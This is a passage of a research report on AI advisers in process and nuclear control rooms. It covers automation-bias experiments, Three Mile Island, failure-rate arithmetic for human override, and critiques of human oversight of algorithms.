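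Instructions from a person did not always work either. In the third scenario, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none did so exclusively. One participant tried to close a window and pressed the emergency shutdown instead, because both buttons were blue.

### Earlier aids in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear plants rely heavily on written procedures, and researchers have long studied how to help operators choose and follow them. Hsieh and colleagues (2012) tested a program that helped people identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The 32 participants were graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators, and all had passed a qualifying test. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, the program cut errors and decision time by 25% each and raised decision accuracy by 18%. Participants also reported less mental effort. The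 study did not measure situation awareness, so it could not have detected the reduced awareness found in the formaldehyde experiments.

That program chose among procedures that engineers had written. An AI adviser that writes its own steps can adapt them to conditions a fixed procedure may not allow for, such as a pump that is already running or a valve that is out of service. But nobody has reviewed those steps before the operator reads them. The formaldehyde aid was a compromise, since it put together its list during the fault but could use only the actions and ranges its designers had built in.

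Kang and Lee (2022) took automation further in nuclear plants, designing a system that monitors the plant during the first minutes of an emergency and picks out the most urgent tasks. In simulated emergencies, it cut the number of tasks for the operator by 95%, which shows how much routine checking a program can take over. But Kang and Lee did not measure operators' awareness either. Their system follows fixed rules, so it has trouble with events that the rules do not cover.

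Xu and colleagues (2008) compared two ways of displaying emergency procedures on a computer and found that the format affected how many errors people made. An AI adviser that words or arranges its steps differently each time could therefore cause errors even when every version is correct.

### Guidance from language models

The formaldehyde results may not apply to language models, which can cover many more faults but can also refer to equipment that doesn't exist or leave out a step. The simulator trials by Alhazmi and by Vyas and Mercangöz included no operators, so they cannot show whether people would follow such steps correctly or understand the plant less well afterwards.

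For maintenance technicians, the evidence is mostly opinion, such as the ratings from Daikin's technicians and the time savings that engineers estimated in Zhou and colleagues' study. Neither comes from a controlled comparison of people working with and without the guidance. The guidance may carry less risk for technicians than for operators, because technicians can often stop and inspect a part before the next step, while a control-room operator has to deal with a plant that keeps changing.

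### Novices and the loss of skill

Participants in the formaldehyde study resembled new recruits more than working operators. In the two groups that Abbas and colleagues compared, people rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5 on average. The time savings are therefore most relevant to beginners. Experienced operators may already know where the backup supply is, and so save less time.

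Experienced operators may also be less inclined to use the aid. Abbas and colleagues looked closely at six people in the AI group. The one with the least industry experience followed the AI's suggestions, while the one with the most relied on the on-screen procedures, recovered more slowly and failed to control the fault. That person still gave the AI a high trust rating. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but the last case suggests that a trust questionnaire may not predict whether someone will use an aid.

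Guidance could teach beginners or keep them from learning. Abbas and colleagues suggest using their system in training, where a short list could direct attention to what matters. But if an operator faces four upsets a year and follows the aid's list in three of them, they work out only one response unaided. They then have little practice to draw on if the aid fails or does not cover a fault.

The formaldehyde experiments cannot show whether operators lose skill by using an aid, because each person took part in one session of about two hours and nobody came back later to run the plant without it. The lower awareness scores suggest how skill might fade, since people who do not think about why a step works are less likely to remember it, but the scores measure understanding during a single fault. A study of skill loss would have to remove the aid from operators who had used it for months, then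 compare how they and colleagues who had never had one handled faults.

The comparison group matters because skills also fade without AI. Operators at a plant like the Toledo refinery, where they often had little practice with upsets, have less skill to lose and might learn something from an adviser that explained its steps. Operators who train regularly on simulators have more to lose if their plant lets the adviser replace that training.

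To limit the drawbacks of step-by-step guidance, Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose reserving the AI for faults that leave no time for the ordinary procedures. Amazu and colleagues propose hiding its suggestions until the operator asks for them, so that people try their own judgement first. Both ideas would keep operators in practice, but hiding the suggestions would delay the early warning that probably accounts for part of the three minutes saved. A plant could avoid that delay by showing the warning at once and the steps only on request. None of the four groups worked that way, so its effect on speed and awareness is unknown.

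## Do operators notice when the advice is wrong?

The guidance in the formaldehyde experiments was mostly correct, so they show little about what happens when it is wrong. Operators can expect mistakes, since the main model in Alhazmi's tests ended a third of its runs with the wrong diagnosis.

The best evidence on whether people notice wrong advice comes from experiments in Berlin, in which students ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Depending on the experiment, between 5% and 74% of participants followed that diagnosis, including some who had already opened the readings that proved it wrong.

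### Bias, complacency and two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount contrary evidence. Complacency is checking an automated system too little. Both are harmless while the system is right, but when it is wrong they can lead to a commission error, in which the operator follows its wrong advice, or an omission error, in which the operator misses something it failed to flag.

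| Term | Example in a control room |
|---|---|
| Complacency | The adviser has been right for months, so the operator accepts its diagnoses without opening the cooling water readings. |
| Automation bias | The adviser blames a fouled surface. The operator sees that the cooling water flow is low, which points to a stuck valve, but decides that the flow meter must be wrong. |
| Commission error | The adviser blames a falling drum level on a faulty gauge. The operator has the gauge recalibrated while the drum goes on leaking. |
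| Omission error | A pump is slowly wearing out and the adviser does not flag it. The operator no longer looks at valve positions and learns of the fault from a level alarm weeks later. |

The distinction between complacency and automation bias matters when choosing a remedy. A reminder to check the flow might help the first operator in the table, but the second has already checked it.

### The Berlin experiments

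Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulation called AutoCAMS, in which automatic controls keep the air in a spacecraft cabin breathable. Now and then a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor fails, and a warning light comes on. The participant must identify the fault and order the right repair, which takes 60 seconds, while controlling the affected system by hand. After a wrong repair, the light stays red. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

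The aid came in three versions. The first only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the steps to take, and the third carried out those steps once the participant confirmed. The psychologists told everyone that the aid could fail and that they should check its diagnoses.

Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer recorded which readings each person had opened. Two to four readings were enough to check most diagnoses.

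*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used the version that lists steps, and also made the aid miss some faults altogether. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used the most automated version and varied how long it worked correctly before it failed. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used all three versions and included a group that had no aid. Another experiment from the same laboratory used the first and third versions to compare rested people with people who had been awake for more than 20 hours.

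The participants were all engineering students. The table leaves out the aid's correct diagnoses during practice.

| Experiment | People with the aid | Correct diagnoses before the wrong one | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened all the readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 11, plus two missed faults | 17 (74%) | About a fifth |
| Manzey and colleagues | 42 | 18 | 18 (43%) | 11 |
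| Reichenbach and colleagues, first wrong diagnosis | 44 | 5 or 20 | 9 (20%) | 5 of the 11 in this row and the next |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, second wrong diagnosis | 44 | 5 or 20 since the first | 2 (5%) | See above |
| Rested group | 16 | 36 | 7 (44%) | Not reported; they opened 62% of the readings on average |
| Sleepless group | 16 | 36 | 1 (6%) | Not reported |

Manzey and colleagues include the results of Reichenbach and colleagues as their second experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence on that point.

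People did worse with the wrong diagnosis than with no aid. Thirteen of the 14 people without an aid identified the fault correctly, compared with 24 of the 42 who had one, so the difficulty of the fault alone does not explain why about four in ten people with the aid got it wrong.

When the aid was right, it helped. Participants with the aid diagnosed nearly 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, compared with 91% for those without it. These figures give a rough idea of how often an aid can be wrong before it does more harm than good. A correct diagnosis raises accuracy by 9 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 36, so the two effects balance when

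9 × (1 − q) = 36 × q

where q is the aid's error rate. The answer is q = 0.2, or one wrong diagnosis in five. The main model in Alhazmi's tests was wrong more often than that, even at the end of its runs. This is only a rough guide, because it treats all faults as equally serious and because people would probably check an aid more carefully if it failed that often.

Manzey and colleagues had expected more commission errors with the more automated versions, but found no clear difference. The wrong diagnosis misled 6 of the 14 people whose aid only diagnosed the fault, 7 of the 14 whose aid also listed steps, and 5 of the 14 whose aid carried them out. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) did find a difference among pilots dealing with ice on a simulated aircraft. Wrong information made the pilots perform worse than with no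 aid, and performance dropped further when the aid also recommended a response.

The most automated version reduced checking in one respect. For the hardest faults, participants had to try a control action and see what happened, as well as read the instruments. People whose aid carried out the repairs often skipped this test. They also gained less practice. After the psychologists removed the aid, the other groups kept the oxygen within its limits better than at the start, while this group did slightly worse. An operator who rejects an adviser's plan needs to be able to control the system without the aid, because they still have to deal with the fault.

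### Looking without seeing

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, the aid's wrong diagnosis misled 18 people, 11 of whom had opened every reading that contradicted it. People who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, but those who missed it spent no longer than usual. This suggests that they missed the contradiction because they weren't paying close attention to the readings they opened.

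Reichenbach and colleagues tested this explanation by stopping the simulation as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asking what the readings had shown. Of the five people who had opened everything and still followed the aid, four could not answer correctly. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it had been much too low. The fifth knew the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why they had followed it. Only 4 of the 77 people who caught the error misremembered the readings.

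Only one of the 11 commission errors in that experiment involved knowingly setting the evidence aside. Six people had not looked at everything, and four had looked without taking it in. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a plant cannot tell from its computer logs whether an operator has checked a diagnosis, because a log shows that someone opened a trend but not whether they noticed it was falling.

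### What makes people check

One wrong diagnosis at the start of the session cut the rate at which people followed a second wrong one from 20% to 5%. People who had seen the aid fail later opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for those who had not, and took no measurably longer to decide. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered over the next 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. A survey of operators' trust might therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they check.

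Reichenbach and colleagues also expected a long run of correct advice to make people careless, but found no sign of it. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 after twenty. The difference could be due to chance. Twenty correct diagnoses also take only about two hours in the simulation, while an operator might work with a reliable adviser for years.

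Surprisingly, sleepless participants opened more of the readings they needed than when rested, and only one of 16 followed the wrong diagnosis. They may have known they were tired and tried to compensate by taking extra care. But they responded more slowly to the side tasks, and those who had used the most automated version struggled more when they had to manage without it. One sleepless night in a laboratory also differs from a long run of night shifts, so these results don't justify relying on tired operators.

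During training, Bahner and colleagues let half of the participants experience two faults that the aid failed to detect, and only told the other half that this could happen. In the test that followed, the aid missed two more faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

Experiencing missed alarms made people more careful than only hearing about them. Between faults, the group that had experienced missed alarms opened 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the group that had only heard about them. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the experienced group failed to notice before the situation became critical, compared with 80% of the other group. At the second missed fault the figures were nearly equal, at 18% and 22%, because the other group had by then experienced a miss too. Each group had only about ten people, but the difference at the first missed fault is too large to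 be explained by chance.

Experiencing missed alarms did not change how people treated the diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and about three quarters of each group followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. By then the aid had missed two faults in both groups. In an earlier study by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), by contrast, wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them watch more closely when the aid gave no alarm.

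This suggests that people judge each function of an aid separately, which is sensible, since a program can be good at detecting faults and bad at explaining them. Trainees therefore need more than a general warning, and experiencing one kind of failure does not prepare them for another. Bahner and colleagues recommend letting trainees experience failures of every function. A simulator course on an AI adviser might include a leak that the adviser does not flag, a stuck valve that it mistakes for fouling, and a fault that it diagnoses correctly but for which it recommends a harmful action, such as lowering the setpoint on a leaking drum.

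None of these studies tested whether the lesson lasts for months. It may also be harder to prepare operators for a language model's errors than for the Berlin aid's, because a language model's errors are more varied. An operator who has learned to suspect invented valve numbers may still accept a plausible but wrong cause.

### The effort of disagreeing

In the Berlin task, anyone who rejected the aid's diagnosis had to find the fault themselves. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this kind of extra effort discourages people from correcting an AI. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers labelled each figure as coming from an AI, though they had chosen them all by hand. All the workers had to flag wrong figures, and half also had to enter the right ones.

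The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence that people correct an AI less often when doing so takes extra effort. That is accurate, but the extra effort also discouraged people from changing figures that were right. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it.

Attitudes towards AI mattered more. People with a favourable view of it missed more errors, and sceptics were more accurate overall. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, which gave suspicious people an advantage. If the adviser had been right 19 times out of 20, the sceptics' habit of rejecting correct figures would have reduced their accuracy more than it did here.

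Workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. If operators are similar, they will notice advice to open a valve that does not exist more easily than advice that is wrong about how a control loop works.

A bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, which seems to conflict with the Berlin finding that one early failure makes people careful. Feedback may explain the difference, because operators cannot become more careful after a wrong diagnosis if they never learn it was wrong. In Berlin the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, whereas Beck and colleagues do not describe telling the workers which of their answers were wrong.

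*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a further difficulty with language models. Their fluent explanations make their advice more believable, and they sound the same on subjects they handle well and badly. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Providing sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Operators would not have that clue if a model gave a consistent explanation of the wrong fault.

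### Rejecting good advice

Operators can also err by ignoring correct advice. Suppose an AI adviser has given several false warnings this month and now correctly reports that a drum is leaking. An operator who dismisses the report loses minutes in which someone could have isolated the leak.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants saw an aircraft for up to ten seconds and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

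| Share of trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The size of that gap is doubtful, because they say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals are too high for that. The 236 cadets each had five of the easier rounds used in this analysis, and four of the nine possible conditions included AI advice, so the cadets should have received advice about 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 times. Random advice on a choice between two answers would contradict the first answer in only about half of those cases, yet the analysis includes 516 trials. Many of the "rejections" may therefore be cases in which the cadet had already given the right answer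 and had nothing to change.

The comparison of how the two groups responded to wrong advice is more reliable. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds. Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues could not test that, and they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an operator who reads the AI's diagnosis first has no answer of their own to defend.

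*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier analysis of the public survey, suggests that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with somewhat more tended to rely on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to a new AI adviser might therefore make some operators overconfident in it.

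One medical study also suggests that professionals do not always benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although the model did well on the same kind of case by itself. The physicians may have discounted its correct answers or asked it the wrong questions.

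### Can students stand in for trained operators?

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue that experiments with the wrong participants exaggerate automation bias. Among the studies they reviewed, the strongest evidence of bias came from online workers with no stake in the task, or from experts working outside their usual role. Experts doing their usual work showed much weaker bias or none. Only 12 of the 41 papers tested the experts the system was meant for.

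The weaker bias in studies of experts is encouraging for control rooms, where operators know the plant and could be hurt if they are wrong. But the reviewed studies differed in many other ways, including how difficult the decisions were, so expertise may not be the reason.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises a counterexample from radiology, a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

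| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists were experts doing the kind of task they do at work, and even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Experience helped, but much less than the review by Ziadeh and Knoche suggests. However, no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have taken less care than usual.

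It is hard to find experiments that give control-room operators or maintenance technicians deliberately wrong advice from a language model. The nearest evidence again comes from physicians. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI advice more often than their seniors do. People also defer to it more when it is harder to check. Both findings suggest that AI advice is most likely to mislead inexperienced operators, the group vendors say it will help most.

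The Berlin results may underestimate how well real operators would do, because the students had hours of training instead of years, they had no colleagues to consult, and nobody would be hurt if they failed. The results may also be too optimistic, because the readings in the simulation always clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. In a real plant, a meter may be missing or faulty, and the evidence may fit two faults equally well.

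Workload could also make wrong advice harder to notice in a real control room. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, finds that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do in an alarm flood. The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice to pathologists, cites one experiment in which people relied on automation more when they had little time and another in which they relied on it less.

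Researchers disagree about how far laboratory results apply to nuclear control rooms. Several laboratory studies had suggested that more automation improves routine performance but makes failures worse, a pattern called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) found no such pattern among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, argues that the experiment did not properly test the prediction. The dispute is about levels of automation, so it does not settle whether expert operators would catch a wrong diagnosis.

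The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, collects data on human performance from novices and licensed operators, and keeps a database of operators' training sessions. Plants that train crews on simulators could use similar sessions to test directly whether operators notice wrong advice. They could let a crew work with an AI adviser for several weeks, include one wrong diagnosis without warning, and compare the result with that of a crew facing the same fault unaided.

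## How much protection does human override give?

Human override means that a person rejects, stops or reverses what an automated system advises or does. For it to prevent a failure, the operator must notice that the advice is wrong and take a better action before the plant trips. In an illustrative calculation, override prevents about a third of the failures that wrong advice would otherwise cause. Override can also cause an accident, as it did at Three Mile Island.

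### Three kinds of override

The mildest override is to reject the advice. If an AI adviser recommends a lower setpoint on a leaking drum and the operator refuses, the setpoint stays where it was. The operator has lost only the time spent on the advice, but still has to deal with the leak.

Stopping an action under way is harder, because the plant has begun to change. If the AI lowers the setpoint itself and the operator restores it five minutes later, the level loop has already drawn off product in that time. The drum is therefore closer to its trip limit than if the operator had refused the change at the start. The operator also has to know that the action has begun and what the setting was before.

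Operators can sometimes also defeat a protective system, for instance by bypassing a trip or turning down emergency cooling. The AI in the OperAItor trials had no means of doing this. But even an AI adviser with no connection to the safety system can weaken it by convincing an operator that the system is responding to a false reading.

Some automated systems act unless a person objects in time. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) that tested such an aid in a simulation like the Berlin one. People who could only veto the aid's repairs spent more time checking its diagnoses than people whose aid merely recommended actions, and they coped better when the aid failed completely. But the veto had a fixed time limit, so the two groups worked under different time pressure, and the result may not be due to the veto itself.

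### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

Emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the system's pressure steady, and feared that the whole system was filling with water. They cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute. But the system was losing water, about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, which was more than a third of its capacity.

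Water no longer covered much of the reactor core, and part of the core melted. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls this the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear plant, although the small release of radioactivity had no detectable health effects. If the operators had left the injection alone, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

The operators could also have saved the plant by closing a backup valve on the same line, which would have stopped the leak. They did not realise that they needed to close it, and water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes. More than 100 alarms had sounded early in the accident, and the printer that recorded them fell more than two hours behind.

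The same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977, and operators there had also interfered with the injection because the pressuriser level was rising. That reactor was at only 9% power, and the leak ended after about 20 minutes without serious consequences. An engineer and a regulator each warned of the danger before 1979, but nobody passed clear instructions to operators at other plants.

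An AI adviser at Three Mile Island could have made the same diagnosis as the operators and recommended the same cut in cooling if it had taken the signal that controlled the indicator light as proof that the valve was closed.

### What an operator needs

An override is useful only if the operator has all four of the following:

- Time to check the advice, choose another action and carry it out before the plant trips.
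- Independent information, meaning a reading that does not come from the adviser or from the instruments it relied on. An adviser's explanation of its own diagnosis does not count.
- Competence to recognise the error and to run the plant without the adviser.
- Authority to refuse the advice and, if necessary, to cut production or shut down without first asking a manager.

The operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours and full control of the pumps, but no direct indication of the valve's position. Their training had not prepared them for this kind of leak, which their simulator could not reproduce. By contrast, any trained operator facing the failed reflux pump in the OperAItor trials would know how to start a standby pump, but might not have time to check an adviser's plan first.

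### The time budget

In the acetone plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, the reflux pump stopped at 10 minutes on the simulation clock and the plant tripped at 16.9 minutes, 414 seconds later. The monitoring routine took about 120 seconds to confirm this fault. The table shows the time left before the trip after subtracting that delay and the average decision time for three versions of the system. All times in the table are in seconds.

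| | GPT-5 nano, rule-based gates | GPT-5 nano, digital twin | Mistral 7B, digital twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| From fault to trip | 414 | 414 | 414 |
| Average decision time | 28 | 118 | 405 |
| Left for the operator, if the AI waits for confirmation | 266 | 176 | −111 |
| Left for the operator, if the pump's alarm starts the AI at once | 386 | 296 | 9 |

With the slowest version, the plant would trip before the operator saw the advice or, at best, nine seconds after they saw it. The decision times are averages over all 20 scenarios, so the decision for this fault might take more or less time.

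Even the fastest version in the table leaves little time. If GPT-5 nano waits for confirmation of the fault, the operator has under four and a half minutes to check the plan, start the pump and let the flow recover. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, the safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) allow an operator five minutes to decide how to respond to a clear alarm in a simple unit, and ten in a complex one. They base these figures partly on nuclear control-room research from 1983, which estimated the chance of a correct diagnosis at 90% after 10 minutes and 99% after 40.

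For this fault, an operator with a response sheet is better off acting on the pump's own alarm. Some other faults leave more time. When the reactor's pressure gauge reads low, the plant takes over three hours to trip, so a person could check any of these systems' plans. But nine of the 18 scenarios that trip the plant do so less than 15 minutes after the first fault. A company therefore has to work out for each fault whether a person has time to approve an adviser's plan.

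### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers have a standard way to estimate how much an operator's response contributes to safety. In layer of protection analysis, they start with how often a fault occurs and multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails when the plant needs it:

accident frequency = fault frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

Suppose a reactor loses its cooling once in ten years, the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten (a probability of failure on demand, or PFD, of 0.1), and the safety instrumented system fails one time in a hundred (a PFD of 0.01). The accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years. Without the operator, it would be once in 1,000 years.

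Operators are usually credited with reducing risk by a factor of ten. HSE gives 0.1 as the typical chance that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system, and 0.01 as the lowest that exceptional care may achieve. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in 2020, a company that claims more than a tenfold reduction must treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system. EEMUA, an engineering users' association, uses the same threshold in its definition, *Safety Related Alarm*.

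Companies have not always kept to this limit. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some gave alarms no credit and others claimed a hundredfold reduction. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot (2022) questions whether companies do enough to make sure operators really succeed 90% of the time.

Bridges and colleagues accept the figure of 0.1 without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit instructions, does not need other people to respond, and can see whether the action is working. The failed reflux pump does not meet the first of these conditions. In such cases they calculate the chance of failure as

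0.0008 × [(250/n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n/1000)²] × multipliers for working conditions

where n is the number of times a year that the operator practises the response, in drills or in earnest. An operator who practises once a year in normal conditions has a failure chance of about 0.022. If the time is barely adequate, the multiplier is 10 and the result is 0.22, which is too high for any credit.

Under the formula, if reliance on an adviser cut an operator's practice from four times a year to once, the chance of failure would more than double, from about 0.010 to 0.022. The exact figures are uncertain because the formula rests partly on the consultants' internal data.

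Bridges and colleagues allow no credit for a response that depends on diagnosing a novel fault. An AI adviser may help most with such faults, as its supporters expect, but a plant that followed this rule could not count that help towards its required level of safety.

### One AI for the alarm and the response

Multiplying safeguards' failure probabilities gives the chance that they all fail only if the failures are independent. Suppose a company counts its AI adviser and the operator as two safeguards, each with a failure chance of 0.1. Multiplying gives a 0.01 chance that both fail. But if operators follow half of the adviser's wrong advice, the chance is at least 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05.

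AI advice can weaken the case for crediting the operator's response, even if the company claims no credit for the AI itself. The figure of 0.1 assumes that the operator sees an alarm and carries out a practised response. If an AI wrongly attributes a low-level alarm to a faulty gauge and recommends recalibrating it, that one error affects both how the operator understands the alarm and what they do about it. A separate alarm-response sheet that told the operator to look for a leak would give them a chance to catch the mistake.

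If the AI's advice caused the upset, its advice on how to respond may be wrong for the same reason. Bridges and colleagues give no credit to an operator for correcting an event that the operator's own error started, because whatever caused the first error, such as tiredness or a faulty instruction, may still be there. Similarly, an AI that recommended a harmful setpoint because it misinterpreted a control loop will probably misinterpret the alarm that follows.

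HSE also expects any software that supports the operator's response to be reliable enough to support the risk reduction the company claims. That would be hard to show for a language model if nobody has measured its error rate on each type of fault.

### The failure rate with advice

A simple formula shows when an adviser makes the operator's response more reliable and how much override contributes. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, meaning that following it would fail to protect the plant. The response can then fail in three ways:

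- The advice is wrong and the operator follows it. If q is the chance of following wrong advice, this has probability p × q.
- The advice is wrong and the operator rejects it, but then makes a mistake. If s is the chance of that mistake, this has probability p × (1 − q) × s.
- The advice is right but the operator fails anyway, for instance by rejecting it or carrying it out badly. If r is the chance of this, it has probability (1 − p) × r.

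Adding them gives

failure rate = pq + p(1 − q)s + (1 − p)r

For illustration, take q = 0.5, s = 0.3 and r = 0.02, and suppose that an operator with no adviser fails one time in ten. The value of q is within the range found in the Berlin experiments. The value of s is higher than one in ten because an operator who has spent time on wrong advice has less time left to find the right action.

| Chance that the advice is wrong | Operator follows all wrong advice (q = 1) | Follows half (q = 0.5) | Rejects all of it (q = 0) |
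|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.052 | 0.034 |
| 0.13 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.056 |
| 0.33 | 0.343 | 0.228 | 0.112 |

With q = 0.5, an adviser that is wrong 5% of the time roughly halves the failure rate, from 0.10 to 0.052. One that is wrong a third of the time more than doubles it, to 0.228. The break-even point is

p = (0.10 − r) ÷ (q + (1 − q)s − r) = 0.08 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 0.13

Override prevents a failure when the operator rejects the wrong advice and then finds the right action. The chance of this is (1 − q)(1 − s), or 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so about two thirds of wrong advice still ends in failure. If a third of the advice is wrong, even an operator who rejects every bad recommendation fails slightly more often than one with no adviser, because rejecting bad advice doesn't reveal the right action.

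Making operators more suspicious can also increase failures. Suppose a warning lowers q from 0.5 to 0.3 but raises r from 0.02 to 0.05 because operators reject more good advice. The failure rate drops from 0.228 to 0.202 with the adviser that is wrong a third of the time, but rises from 0.052 to 0.073 with the adviser that is wrong 5% of the time.

All these inputs are illustrative, and no plant has published its own figures. The value of p is especially hard to estimate because an error rate for diagnoses, such as the one in three in Alhazmi's tests, is not an error rate for actions.

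The unaided failure rate must cover the same faults as p. An unaided rate of 0.10 might be right for a practised response to a clear alarm, but comparing it with an adviser's error rate on obscure faults would make the adviser look worse than it is, because operators would also do badly on those. If operators alone failed on 40% of the obscure faults and the other inputs stayed the same, the adviser would break even at p = 0.60. For a failed pump with its own alarm, unaided operators might fail only 2% of the time, and no adviser could then improve on them unless it also lowered r.

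### Does oversight only shift the blame?

Some critics argue that a human with the power to override often protects the company and its technology more than the public. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the automated system.

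Three Mile Island is one of Elish's main cases. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that this account left out the designers who gave them misleading displays, the managers who cut corners on valve tests, and the regulators who tolerated it.

An AI adviser could put operators in the same position. Suppose a company requires them to approve every recommendation, but the software takes so long that they have only 30 seconds to decide. After an accident, the record would show that an operator approved the action, but not that 30 seconds was too short for anyone to check it.

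Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in settings such as courts and welfare offices. Green concludes that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide this oversight. The policies may then make matters worse by giving agencies a false sense of security about adopting flawed algorithms and by letting vendors and agencies shift responsibility onto front-line staff.

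A false sense of security could cancel out the benefit of a human check by leading a company to accept a less accurate adviser. Suppose a company would insist on a 5% error rate if nobody checked the adviser's advice, but accepts 10% because operators can refuse it. With the illustrative values, the failure-rate formula gives 6.9% for the first adviser, even if operators follow everything it recommends, and 8.3% for the second, with operators rejecting half of its wrong advice.

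Override could improve safety even if Elish's argument is right, since an operator may receive too much blame for one accident and still have prevented several others. An imperfect human check is also better than none if it does not delay the response and the company would have bought the same AI adviser without it.

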